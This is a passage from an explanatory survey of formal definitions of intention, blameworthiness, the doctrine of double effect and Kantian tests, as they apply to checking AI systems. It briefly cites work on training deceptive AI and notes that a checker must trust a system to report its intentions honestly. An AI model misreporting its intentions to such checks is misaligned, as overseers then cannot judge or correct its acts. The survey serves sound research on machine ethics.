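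Ward and colleagues' repair is to hold an outcome fixed in some settings and leave it alone in others. They call this a contextual intervention. They also compare whole policies, which specify what the agent does in each situation, where the earlier definition compares single acts. An agent with policy π intentionally causes an outcome in a particular setting if we can find a set of variables *Y* that includes the outcome, and for each variable a set of settings that includes this one, such that:

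```
(a)  EU(π) ≤ EU(π′) for some policy π′ in the reference set,
     with each variable in Y held at its value under π,
     but only in the settings chosen for it

(b)  no smaller choice of variables or settings meets condition (a)
```

In the last row of the table, we fix the viewing only on evenings when the user is awake. This is enough to make the wrong genre as good as the addictive content, so condition (b) excludes the evenings when the user is asleep. The algorithm therefore intentionally causes the viewing while the user is awake, but not the viewing during sleep.

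The repaired definition also handles the doctor's case correctly, without having to identify the best outcome. If the patient were going to survive anyway in the settings where the operation works, the doctor would have no reason to operate. In the settings where it fails, the patient dies with or without the operation, so fixing the death there changes nothing.

In another of the paper's examples, a spy sends false signals to lure submarines into a minefield. The spy intentionally causes a submarine to go east in the settings where the mines are in the east. If the signal doesn't arrive and the submarine enters the minefield at random, the spy has not intentionally caused that, even though the spy wanted it to happen.

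Ward and colleagues prove that whenever an agent intentionally causes an outcome under their definition, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model. The main step of the proof concerns any setting where the outcome would have been the same under the alternative policy. Holding the outcome fixed there would change nothing, so a smaller set of settings would be enough, and condition (b) excludes that setting. Agents therefore cannot intentionally cause anything they believe will happen whatever they do. The converse does not hold, since Bob's fire causes the loss of Alice's car but he does not intend it.

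They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the causal graph has a path of arrows from the agent's decision through the outcome to its utility. This can settle some cases without numbers. Bob's graph has no arrow from the car to his utility, so he cannot intend its destruction. But a path is not enough to show intent. If Bob were fond of the car, there would be an arrow from it to his utility, and he still would not intend its destruction.

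*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* uses this definition to test for intent in deception, but applies it to how a system was designed. An outcome counts as intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture. That seems to be a different question because it concerns the designers' reasons, and a trained system may pursue outcomes its designers never considered.

### Ashton's requirements

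Both definitions draw more on philosophy and psychology than on law. The computer scientist Hal Ashton instead started from criminal law and asked what a definition of intent would need for a court to apply it to an algorithm. Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) lists twelve requirements, including that the agent must have a choice and must do something, since merely daydreaming about a crime is not intending it. Ward and colleagues use a list of seven. The table applies these to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition (2018) and to Ward and colleagues' (2024).

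| Requirement | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents intend only effects of their acts that they foresee | partly | yes |
| The outcome need not be likely | yes | yes |
| Foresight depends on the agent's own beliefs | yes | yes |
| Intent does not depend on success | yes | yes |
| Whoever intends an end intends the necessary means | yes | yes |
| Side effects can be indirectly intended | no | no |
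| Intending a future result requires commitment to the future act | only if "acts" are whole strategies | yes |

The 2018 definition only partly meets the first requirement. In the example of the sleeping viewer, the algorithm foresees that the user may sleep, but none of its actions cause the sleep.

Some of the other requirements come from cases that lawyers have argued over. An assassin who shoots from so far away that he will probably miss, but hits, has still killed intentionally. Otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity. Both definitions count this killing as intentional, because they require only that the agent give the outcome some chance.

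A bomber whose bomb turns out to be a dud also intended to kill. In English law, the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 allows a conviction for attempting the impossible, judged on the facts as the accused believed them to be. Ward and colleagues' definition needs a little interpretation to cover this case. The bomber does not intentionally cause deaths in the setting where the bomb is a dud, because nobody dies in it. But he planted the bomb for the sake of the settings in which he thought it would work, and he intentionally causes deaths in those settings.

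The requirement about means has an English precedent from 1960. A man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption, and the court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, even though this was only a means to his goal. The counterfactual test gives the same result, because the man would not have needed to offer a bribe if the mayor had been going to take one anyway.

Ashton's own definition of direct intent is less discriminating. It requires that the agent had a choice, could observe the result, could foresee causing it, and aimed for it. But it also lets a court infer that aim if the agent could have done something less likely to cause the result. Taken literally, this would mean Bob directly intended the loss of Alice's car, since he could have left the matches in the drawer.

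### Side effects that count anyway

Neither definition meets the requirement about side effects, because both capture only direct intent. In an example from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but knows they are virtually certain to die if it explodes.

Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, assigns numerical values to the case. The owner of a plane can plant a bomb or go shopping. The insurance is worth 100 to him, shopping 1, and the deaths of everyone on board some negative number *k*.

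- Planting the bomb is worth 100 + *k*.
- Going shopping, if the insurer pays anyway, is worth 101. This is more than 100 + *k*, so he intends the payment.
- Going shopping, if the passengers die anyway, is worth 1 + *k*. This is less than 100 + *k*, so he does not intend the deaths.

He will plant the bomb only if 100 + *k* is at least 1, so *k* must be at least −99. This means everyone's lives together matter less to him than the money. But if he minds the deaths or is indifferent to them, he does not intend them according to the test for direct intent.

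English courts would not. Under a direction that dates from the case of *R v Woollin*, a jury may find that a defendant intended to kill if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and the defendant knew it. Ashton therefore adds a definition of oblique intent to both Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account and an earlier one by Kleiman-Weiner and others. Suppose an agent does *a* intending some outcome. The agent obliquely intends a separate outcome if its probability is above a threshold *C* in either of two calculations:

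1. the probability of the side effect, given that the agent does *a*;
2. the probability of the side effect, given that the agent does *a* and the intended outcome occurs.

The second calculation handles unreliable bombs. If the bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers have only a 1.5% chance of dying, which is well below any sensible threshold. But if the insurer pays, the plane must have exploded, and the passengers are certain to be dead. So the owner obliquely intends their deaths even if the bomb is unreliable. Bob obliquely intends the loss of Alice's car on either calculation.

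This definition is practical because it needs no utilities for the side effect. A court needs to know how likely the side effect was and that the agent was pursuing something else, but not how much the agent minded the side effect. The drawback is that the definition covers trivial and even merciful side effects. For example, the owner of the plane obliquely intends not to go shopping, which Ashton finds slightly strange but unimportant, and a dental patient obliquely intends the pain.

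A more troubling case is a father who throws his child out of a burning building, knowing that the child will be badly hurt but would otherwise die in the fire. The legal scholar J.C. Smith proposed an exception for people whose purpose is to avoid the result in question. Ashton thinks such cases begin to involve the doctrine of double effect.

### What the test needs

Checking whether an agent intended an act is fairly easy, because the number of steps grows polynomially with the number of settings and acts. Checking whether the agent intended an outcome is harder, because the checker has to find a sufficient set of variables and rule out every smaller set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which would probably make it harder than NP-complete problems, for which no fast general method is known.

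With 30 outcome variables, there are more than a billion possible sets of outcomes. But usually only a few outcomes matter to any one agent. If the checker can assume that no relevant set has more than three members, only 4,525 non-empty sets remain, and in general a fixed limit of *k* members makes the problem polynomial. Ward and colleagues' definition adds a search through sets of settings, and a variable with ten possible settings has 1,024 such sets.

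The inputs may be a bigger problem than the computation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that agents do not "have" complete probabilities and utilities, and that constructing them takes real effort. Ashton adds that the utilities have to cover worlds that make no sense, such as one in which the insurer pays for a plane that never exploded. It is unclear whether the owner should get his 100 in that world.

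The answer can change the verdict. Suppose that a modeller assigns Bob a utility of 100 only in worlds where he receives a payment *and* his garage has burned down, because those are the only worlds in which insurers pay. If we fix the payment but Bob doesn't light the fire, his utility is zero, so the payment fails the test. If we fix the burning of the garage, the insurer pays and his utility is 100. By this test, Bob intends the fire but not the money, which is clearly wrong. The modeller has to assign utility to the money itself, even in a world that he thinks could never occur.

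Some learning agents, such as model-free reinforcement learning agents, have no model of what their acts cause, so they may not have the beliefs that the definition requires. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* suggests that training could take the place of belief. If the agent came to prefer an act because it made a rewarded outcome more likely, one could perhaps say that it acts because it believes the act will produce that outcome. The paper leaves open whether this stretches the word "belief" too far. Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version of their test, which depends only on whether the agent changes what it does.

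### Blame without intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame separately from intention. Their degree of blameworthiness is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on how much the agent could have reduced the chance of a bad outcome and at what cost. For an act *a* and an alternative *a′*, it is:

```
δ     = max(0, Pr(outcome if a) − Pr(outcome if a′))
blame = δ × (N − max(0, cost(a′) − cost(a))) / N
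```

The agent's overall blameworthiness for *a* is the highest value over all the alternatives. *N* is larger than the cost of any act, and the larger it is, the less the cost of an alternative reduces the agent's blameworthiness.

Suppose that six people will die unless someone pulls a lever. Pulling it cannot save five of them but reduces the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2. If pulling the lever costs nothing, a bystander who doesn't pull it has a blameworthiness of 0 for each of the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth. Suppose instead that a man could save a stranger only by giving up his own life, at a cost of 100. If he does nothing, δ is 1. His blameworthiness is about 0.09 with *N* = 110, but 0.9 with *N* = 1,000. Whoever sets *N* therefore decides how much we may ask of people.

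Bob could have reduced the chance of losing Alice's car from 1 to 0 by leaving the matches in the drawer, which would have taken no effort and put him in no danger. So on this measure he is fully blameworthy for the car's destruction, even though he did not directly intend it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge blame using the probabilities that the agent ought to have had, which may differ from the agent's own. A driver who has had several beers may sincerely think an accident unlikely, and a lazy doctor may not have read the warning about a drug. Someone who thinks Ruth should have inspected the beams can therefore blame her for what she told the traveller without accusing her of intending to mislead anyone.

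Backup causes are a problem for the measure. In an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith. If he hadn't, a man called Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. If Black was certain to succeed, Smith's chance of dying was 1 either way, so Jones has a blameworthiness of 0 for a death he intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result, partly because such certainty is unrealistic. Any chance that Black would have failed makes Jones blameworthy to some degree.

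In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) argues that an agent can be responsible for an outcome without having made it more likely. Suppose that two assassins aim at the same victim and each is sure that the other will shoot. Neither can change the victim's chance of dying, so neither would be responsible if responsibility required making the death more likely. Beckers also holds an agent responsible for an outcome they caused if an alternative action would have left the outcome just as likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause. Each assassin had such an alternative, which was to hold fire, so both are responsible.

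Beckers looks at the chance of the outcome first because someone who cared only about not being a cause might act in a way that makes the outcome more likely. For example, an assassin might think there is a 0.6 chance that a colleague will set off a bomb. If the assassin flips his own switch, the bomb is certain to explode, but the chance that he will be a cause of the explosion falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

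The definitions of intention have the same problem as the measure of blame. If an assassin is sure that the victim will die whatever the assassin does, holding the death fixed changes nothing, so the definitions do not count him as intending it. A modeller can avoid this by adding a variable for whether the assassin's own bullet hits. If he is paid only for a hit, the definitions then count him as intending the hit.

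## The doctrine of double effect as a formal test

Using a definition of intention, a checker can conclude that Bob meant to get the insurance money and did not mean to destroy Alice's car. To judge his act, the checker also needs a norm that makes permissibility depend partly on intention. The best-known candidate is the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harms as side effects of pursuing a good end but forbids them as means to it.

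Thomas Aquinas used the idea to defend killing in self-defence, where the defender aims to save his own life and the attacker's death is "beside the intention". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes four conditions that Joseph Mangan formulated in 1949. In short:

- The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
- The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect does not produce the good one.
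- There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

### Five conditions for a theorem prover

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote the doctrine in a logic with operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. The logic also tracks events and the states that events start or end. An act complies with the doctrine if it meets five conditions:

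1. The act is not forbidden. A theorem prover, given a description of the situation, must fail to derive a duty not to perform the act.
2. The net utility of the act exceeds a threshold, γ. The checker adds the utility of the states that the act starts and subtracts the utility of those it ends, at every moment up to a chosen horizon. Moving the horizon further away makes the test stronger.
3. The agent intends at least one good effect.
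4. The agent does not intend any bad effect. Again, the prover only has to fail to derive such an intention.
5. No bad effect is a means to a good one. The checker deletes every formula that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect, and looks at whether the good effect still occurs. If it no longer does, the bad effect was a means.

To illustrate the deletion test, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a stone that someone throws at a window. Without the stone the window stays whole, so the throw is a means of breaking it. They call the definition far from perfect but good enough for a first attempt. (The formula as printed keeps the statements it should delete, but their explanation makes the intention clear.)

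Their informal version also requires that the agent would rather not have to perform the act at all. They leave this condition out of the formal version because it needs a difficult kind of counterfactual reasoning. A later version, in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019), restates the first two conditions in terms of what the agent believes. An agent who honestly but wrongly expects an act to do more good than harm can then comply with the doctrine, even if the mistake comes from carelessness.

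### The switch and the push

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the conditions on two versions of the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments about a runaway tram. In their model, the trolley moves one position per time step, and two people are trapped on the track at positions 4 and 5.

In the switch case, the agent can divert the trolley at position 3 onto a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the push case, there is no side track, but the agent can push the third person onto the main track at position 3. The collision will kill that person and stop the trolley.

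Each death has a utility of −1, everything else has a utility of 0, and γ is 0.5. If we count each death once, doing nothing has a utility of −2 and either intervention has a utility of −1, so intervening raises utility by 1.

| Condition | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| The act is not forbidden | met | met |
| Net utility is above 0.5 | met | met |
| The agent intends a good effect | met | met |
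| The agent intends no bad effect | met | met |
| No bad effect is a means to a good one | met | not met |

If we delete the third person from the switch case, the trolley still turns onto the side track and the two people live. If we delete that person from the push case, nothing stops the trolley. Flipping the switch therefore complies with the doctrine and pushing does not, which is the verdict its supporters want.

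The models are small, with 39 formulas for the switch and 38 for the push. Simulating each case with and without the act took 0.6 to 1.1 seconds per run. Checking the first, third and fourth conditions for both cases took 0.57 seconds, and checking the last took 0.49 seconds for the switch and 0.055 for the push. Larger problems could be much harder, since no procedure can settle every question in first-order logic. The method also cannot represent uncertainty, so it could not assess an operation that might kill the patient.

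The two conditions about intention don't distinguish the two acts in these tests, because both acts meet them. Someone who pushes a man in front of a trolley to stop it plainly intends to use him, and probably intends to harm him, but the prover finds neither intention because it derives the agent's intentions from a duty. The modellers state that the agent ought to save the two people, and under a rule of the logic, an agent who knows the situation and believes it has this duty intends to fulfil it. Nothing in the model implies an intention to kill the third person, so the fourth condition holds by default.

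This way of deriving intentions favours the agent. If Karl knows that he ought to warn travellers about the bridge, the same rule implies that he intends to warn them, even while he tells them it is safe. The fourth condition requires only that the prover find no bad intention, so an agent can meet it just because it has been poorly described.

### Two driving systems

Intention matters more in another of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's examples. Two driving systems, d1 and d2, must each hit either a person or a dog. They have the same options and utility function, but d2 has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Both hit the dog. The act complies with the doctrine when d1 performs it but not when d2 does, so a checker given only the options, utilities and acts cannot judge both correctly.

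d2 likes killing dogs but has the same utilities as d1, which makes most sense if the shared utilities are the checker's measure of how good each outcome is, and not what each system wants. If we also know what each system wants, we can tell the two apart with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's counterfactual test. Suppose the person's survival is worth 100 to both systems, while the dog's death is worth −1 to d1 and 1 to d2.

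| | d1 | d2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits the dog | 99 | 101 |
| Hits the person | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses the person, who survives anyway | 100 | 100 |
| Chooses the person, but the dog dies anyway | −1 | 1 |
| Chooses the person, who survives anyway, but the dog dies anyway | 99 | 101 |

Once the person's survival is certain, d1 has no reason to hit the dog, so it does not intend the dog's death. For d2, the other choice becomes as good as hitting the dog only if we guarantee both the person's survival and the dog's death, so d2 intends both. Even a very slight liking for the dog's death is enough for this result, though d2 would have hit the dog without that liking.

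Govindarajulu and Bringsjord deny that one can always derive intentions from utilities. Winning a million dollars has high utility, but most people think it is out of reach and so do not intend to win it. This is a good objection to using utilities alone, but it does not rule out the counterfactual test, because that test also uses the agent's beliefs about what its acts are likely to cause.

The checker needs information from inside the system. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require at least a record of what the system intends and what it is forbidden to do. A planning program with an explicit goal can supply the intention. If a system reveals only its inputs and outputs, they consider verification impossible. One could ask such a system to state its intentions, but would have to trust it to report them honestly.

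### Causal agency models and the event calculus

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) uses a simpler representation, the causal agency model, which is a causal model with utilities and a list of what the agent intends by each act. The modeller writes this list, so one could distinguish d1 from d2 by putting the dog's death on d2's list. A harm counts as a means if the harm and a good effect both occur, and the good effect would not have occurred without the harm.

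In one case, a care robot tries to get Mr Smith to exercise. It falsely tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it cannot motivate him, and he becomes healthier as a result. His false belief has a utility of −1 and his health has a utility of 5. The checker rules out the lie because the false belief is a means to his health.

The list of intentions in this model contains the lie and Mr Smith's health but not his false belief, which the means condition covers instead. On the traditional definition, a speaker who does not intend to be believed is not lying.

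In another case, a boat with four people aboard is about to sink, and the crew can save three of them by throwing the heaviest overboard. The checker permits this. The man would have drowned with the others anyway, so by the simple test of causation the crew did not cause his death. The fuller definition that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use does count throwing him overboard as a cause, since he would have lived if the boat had somehow stayed afloat with him aboard. But the verdict would be the same. In the model, getting him off the boat saves the others and his death is a further result, so the death is a side effect. (The difficulty of separating a harm from a means that comes so close to it is known as the problem of closeness.)

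*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) uses a version of the event calculus, a logic for working out which states hold after a series of events. Its program traces what each act leads to, and a separate module specifies what counts as good. The framework equates intending an event with using it as a means, and does not represent intentions directly. An act therefore fails the test if it causes a bad event that leads to a good one.

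They apply the test to a doctor choosing among three experimental treatments, each for a group of 100 patients. One treatment, Gamma, cures 50 people, but 30 of them recover fully only because they receive organs from the 30 who die. The table shows the net weight of each treatment's effects and the verdict under two accounts of the good.

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | If the good is helping patients | If the good is respecting the right to life |
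|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5, forbidden | 60, permitted |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5, permitted | 50, permitted |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20, forbidden | 40, forbidden |

Gamma fails under both accounts because the deaths lead to cures. The verdict on Alpha differs between them because leaving a patient unchanged helps nobody but respects the patient's right to life. The 65 unchanged patients therefore count in Alpha's favour under the second account, although Alpha kills more people than it cures.

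| | Where intentions come from | When a harm is a means | Good required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | The prover derives them | Without the people and things involved in the harm, the good effect no longer follows | Net utility above γ |
| Lindner and colleagues | The modeller lists them | Without the harm, the good effect would not have occurred | Net utility above 0 |
| Berreby and colleagues | The program infers them from means | The harm leads to a good event | Net weight of at least 0 |

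The program of Berreby and colleagues would give d1 and d2 the same verdict. Killing the dog is not what saves the person, so the dog's death is not a means for either system, and the program has no way to represent that d2 enjoys it.

All three formal versions are stricter about small harms than the doctrine is. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dentist may probe a sore tooth and ask where it hurts, which uses pain as a means to a diagnosis. The doctrine allows this, but it traditionally prohibits using grave harms as means, such as killing an innocent person. The formal versions ban any means with a negative value, however small, which is also why the smart home that Dennis and Fisher describe would not turn on its lights during a fire. One could restrict the means condition to grave harms, but would first have to list them.

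In another respect, the formal versions are too lenient. Plausible accounts of the doctrine require agents to look for a less harmful way of achieving the same good. Berreby and colleagues point out that their version evaluates each act without comparing it to the alternatives. It would still permit Beta even if another treatment cured the same 30 patients and killed nobody.

Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, objects to reading proportionality as a sum of utilities. Addition looks easy in trolley cases because the people are anonymous. If the one person on the side track is the agent's eight-year-old daughter and the five on the main track are escaped murderers, Moschella thinks counting lives is not enough to determine whether diverting the trolley is proportionate. Moschella defends a theory of natural law on which basic goods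 such as life, knowledge and friendship have no common measure. If that is right, a checker needs substantive rules about which goods can justify which harms, and γ cannot replace them.

### Does intention affect whether an act is permissible?

The checker forbids d2 from hitting the dog, but the only alternative is to hit the person, which is surely worse. If intention can make an act impermissible, d2 has no permissible option in a situation where d1 has an obvious one.

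The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought such results absurd. *We don't torture* (Holton, 2017) quotes a passage in which she imagines a doctor asking a hospital official whether the law permits giving a dying patient the lethal dose of morphine he has requested. The official replies that it does if the doctor aims only to relieve pain, but not if the doctor aims to cause death. Thomson says that the answer should surely depend on the patient's condition and wishes. A doctor who relishes the death of a disliked patient has a serious moral fault, but the patient should not have to wait for a nicer doctor to come on duty.

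In *Intention and Permissibility* (Scanlon and Dancy), T. M. Scanlon develops a similar argument of Thomson's about war. A commander plans to bomb a munitions factory. The raid will kill some civilians nearby and probably also weaken public support for the war. If the commander asks the prime minister whether the raid is permissible, it would be strange for the prime minister to reply that it depends on whether the commander would intend the deaths.

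According to Thomson, people confuse whether an act is permissible with whether the person who does it is bad. Scanlon partly agrees, but distinguishes using a moral principle to decide what to do from using it to assess how someone decided. Suppose you break a promise in order to make money. We can criticise you for treating the money as a good enough reason. But the act was wrong because you had promised, and you could have seen this beforehand without examining your motives.

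Scanlon applies the same distinction to cases that seem to favour double effect. A hospital may give its whole supply of a drug to five patients even if another patient, who needs all of it, will die. It may not withhold the drug from that patient so that his organs can save five people who need transplants. Scanlon argues that other patients' need for the drug justifies an exception to the duty to treat him, while their need for his organs does not. Double effect would instead explain the difference by whether the doctors intend his death. A doctor who withholds the drug without a justification will usually have a bad intention as well, so it is easy to mistake the intention for what makes the act wrong.

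Scanlon accepts that intention sometimes matters. If you tell a friend your strategy for an election, it is wrong for her to keep listening when she secretly intends to run for the same post. But he says this is wrong because you are confiding in her on a false assumption. He leaves open whether an intention itself ever makes an act wrong.

Defenders of the doctrine reply in several ways. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, argues that the objection misunderstands how intention enters the doctrine, and reformulates the doctrine using the distinction between a type of act and a particular instance of it. Moschella argues for applying the strictest rules to what people intend. One reason is that our choices shape our character in a way that side effects do not. Another is that we fully control our choices, while their effects on the world also depend on other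 people and on luck. Moschella adds that no one could follow an absolute ban on damaging basic goods, including as a side effect, because every choice neglects some good, as when someone spends an evening writing a paper instead of seeing friends.

Holton questions whether one can hold an act fixed and vary only the intention. Murder, torture, theft and fraud are all defined partly by intention, so changing the intention often changes the act. Holton also doubts that one could write an effective rule against torture without a concept that includes intention. A rule against causing detainees any pain or humiliation is too broad, since capture itself can be humiliating, while a list of banned techniques would encourage interrogators to invent new ones. But he expects intention to matter little to permissibility in cases that no established concept covers, including many of the disputed cases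 about euthanasia and war.

If Thomson and Scanlon are right, intentions should be examined when auditing a system, not when testing each act. A checker that approves acts in advance should then drop the conditions about intention and let both driving systems hit the dog. An inspector would still need to know that d2 likes killing dogs, because it may swerve towards one on an empty road.

The means condition could survive in modified form, since it depends on causes, not desires. As it stands, all three formal versions would forbid the factory raid if weaker support for the war counts as a good effect, because civilian deaths help to produce it. Scanlon thinks the raid is permissible if it would be permissible as an attack on the factory alone. One way to formalise this is to ignore any benefit the harm produces and check whether the remaining good is enough. The raid then passes if destroying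 the factory is important enough. The switch also passes, but the push fails because all of its benefit comes from the man being hit.

If the defenders are right, the checker needs the agent's intentions before it can approve the act, and it also needs a policy for agents like d2. Holton suggests that a hospital that learns a doctor wants to kill a patient out of revenge should, if possible, change the roster to put a compassionate doctor in charge. The equivalent for a car would be to hand control to another system, which is only possible if there is time.

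### Evidence from human judgment

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord support the doctrine partly with psychology, citing a study by Marc Hauser and colleagues that used 19 trolley problems. Many participants made choices that fitted double effect, regardless of their background or the order of the problems. Such findings are a reason to use the doctrine in a machine that is supposed to judge as people do, but Thomson can still object that people are confusing the act with the agent.

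Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built a computational model to explain how people judge intention and permissibility in standard and new trolley problems. The model infers an agent's intention from its choice, then uses that intention to predict how permissible people will find the act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say the model's approach to intention is similar in spirit to their own. The model uses influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions, uncertain events and values, and compares the act with every available alternative.

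In the switch case, a test of this kind treats the death of the person on the side track as unintended, because someone who wants to save the others would still divert the trolley if that person were going to die anyway. In the push case, the agent would have no need to push anyone if a body were already going to block the track. The model can therefore explain why people object more to the push even though the number of deaths is the same. But it assumes that people decide what the agent intended before they decide whether the act was permissible.

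Joshua Knobe's 2003 experiment suggests that moral judgment can also come before the judgment of intent. Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to read a short story about a company chairman. In one version, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. The other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

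Of those who read about harm, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about help said that he helped it intentionally. The chairman's goals, knowledge and indifference are the same in both stories, so any definition of intention based only on such facts must give the same answer for both. The counterfactual test counts both effects as unintended, because the chairman would have wanted the programme for its profits in either case.

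This does not refute the counterfactual test, because Knobe asked whether the chairman acted "intentionally", and people can do something intentionally without aiming at it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about double effect. Suppose a driver diverts a trolley to spare a rare wildflower and kills a track worker. People who disapprove may be inclined to say the driver intended the death, but to call the same death a side effect if the diversion saves five lives. If so, the distinction between intended and foreseen effects may partly express a moral judgment people have already made.

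A formal test can separate whether an agent intended a harm from whether the benefit justified it. The worker's death is not a means to saving either the five people or the flower, but diverting the trolley for the flower fails the test because a flower is not worth a life. This separation works only if the inputs are neutral. If developers ask people to label which harms a system intended and then feed those labels into the test, its findings about intent will partly reflect the labellers' disapproval. It would probably be safer to ask them whether the system would have acted the same way if its action would not have caused the harm.

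## Kantian tests of means and purposes

Someone who applies the doctrine of double effect describes an act and examines the intention behind it separately. This approach is open to Thomson's objection that we learn about the agent from the intention, not about the act. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, judged the two together by assessing a maxim, the principle on which an agent acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives its form as doing some act, in some circumstances, to achieve some end. Ruth and Karl therefore act on different maxims, since only Karl speaks in order to mislead.

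Kant's supreme moral principle, the categorical imperative, determines which maxims we may act on. He stated it in several ways, two of which have formal versions. Under the humanity formula, we must never treat people merely as means, but always also as ends. Under the formula of universal law, we may act only on a maxim that we can at the same time will as a law for everyone. Neither formula refers to particular acts, which appeals to programmers because nobody has to list the forbidden acts first.

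### The humanity formula in a causal model

Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, start from a causal model in which the modeller lists the goals of each act. They add a list of the people who matter morally, including the agent, and a record of whom each act or consequence affects, for better or worse. The definitions are then short:

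- An act treats people as ends if at least one of its goals affects them positively and none of its goals affects them negatively.
- An act uses people as means if the act, or something it causes, affects them, and a goal would not have come about without it.
- An act is permissible if it treats everyone it uses as a means as an end too.

In one example, a man gives flowers to a friend only because Celia will be happy to see how pleased the friend is.

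```
friend_happy = give_flowers
celia_happy  = friend_happy
goals:         celia_happy
```

The friend's happiness affects the friend, and Celia would not be happy without it, so the giver uses the friend as a means. His only goal concerns Celia, so he does not treat the friend as an end, and the act is impermissible even though everyone benefits. If he also wants to please the friend, the modeller adds friend_happy to the goals, and giving the same flowers becomes permissible. Lindner and Bentzen point out that utilitarianism and the doctrine of double effect would allow both versions.

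Lindner and Bentzen also offer a stricter reading, on which an act uses people as means if any of its consequences affects them, even one that serves no goal. The readings differ on diverting the trolley. The person on the side track is not a means on the first reading, because the five would live even if that person survived. On the stricter reading, that person is a means and none of the agent's goals benefits them, so diverting the trolley is impermissible. They leave the choice of reading to the modeller.

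Jon, who misleads the traveller with a true remark, fails the test on either reading, although checks on wording could not catch him. If Jon wants the traveller to hold a false belief about the bridge, and that belief is bad for the traveller, then Jon does not treat the traveller as an end. The same goes for Karl. Ruth passes because she wants the traveller to cross safely and, in her model of the world, he will.

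The definition of an end is more doubtful. It allows a man to amputate his own leg in order to survive, because his survival is the goal and benefits him. By the same reasoning, it allows the care robot to lie to Mr Smith about the junkyard if the robot's only goal is his health, although the double-effect checker rejected that lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects being an end with consent instead. A passenger may use a taxi driver as a means of transport by behaving in a way the driver could agree to, for instance by paying the agreed price. Mr Smith cannot agree to a lie that works only if he doesn't know about it. For Lindner and Bentzen, benefit takes the place of consent, so the passenger must have the driver's earnings among the goals of the ride. (They say that their aim is to contribute to machine ethics, not to get close to a correct interpretation of Kant.)

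The basic definition doesn't cover someone who lets a stranger drown, because that person doesn't use the stranger as a means. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a second principle, that an agent should choose a permissible act whose goals benefit the most people. They found no satisfactory way to represent Kant's claim that it is wrong to waste one's talents. Their model does rule out his example of a false promise, in which a man borrows $100 and intends to keep it forever, because the goal harms the lender. But the model contains no promise and nothing about what the lender believes, so it would represent a plain theft the same way.

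### Karli's promise

The formula of universal law deals with the promise itself. Kant's argument is that if everybody in need made false promises to get money, no one would believe them. Philosophers disagree about where exactly the contradiction lies. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, distinguishes three readings:

- On the logical reading, the act would become inconceivable, because the practice of promising would die out.
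- On the teleological reading, the maxim would conflict with some natural purpose.
- On the practical reading, the act would no longer achieve the agent's purpose if everyone used it for that purpose.

Korsgaard defends the practical reading, partly because the logical one fails to rule out some violent acts. Suppose a mother wants to sleep, so she kills children who cry at night. Killing would still be conceivable if every mother did this, so there is no logical contradiction. Korsgaard also insists that a maxim include the agent's reason, because the test is whether that reason is good enough.

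Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, turns the practical reading into a logic. The main example is Karli (no relation to the villager Karl), who wants to travel but has no money. She promises to repay her friend Jan and has no intention of doing so. Her maxim is an act done for a purpose:

```
For( Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)),  HasTravelMoney(karli) )
```

To universalise it, Olson replaces the names with variables. The agent, and anyone named in the purpose, becomes "every agent". Anyone named only in the act becomes "some agent". The result is a law under which everyone who shares Karli's purpose acts as she does:

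```
for every agent x:
    if x wills HasTravelMoney(x)
    then for some agent y, Does(x, falsePromise(y))
```

The test supposes that Karli wills this law and also wills to act on her own maxim. If a contradiction follows, the maxim is impermissible. The proof relies on three rules about willing:

- Nobody wills both a thing and its opposite.
- Whoever wills something also wills everything it entails.
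- To act on a maxim is to do the act and to will the purpose, and the act must be a cause of the purpose.

It also needs three facts about the world:

- Somebody other than Karli wants travel money.
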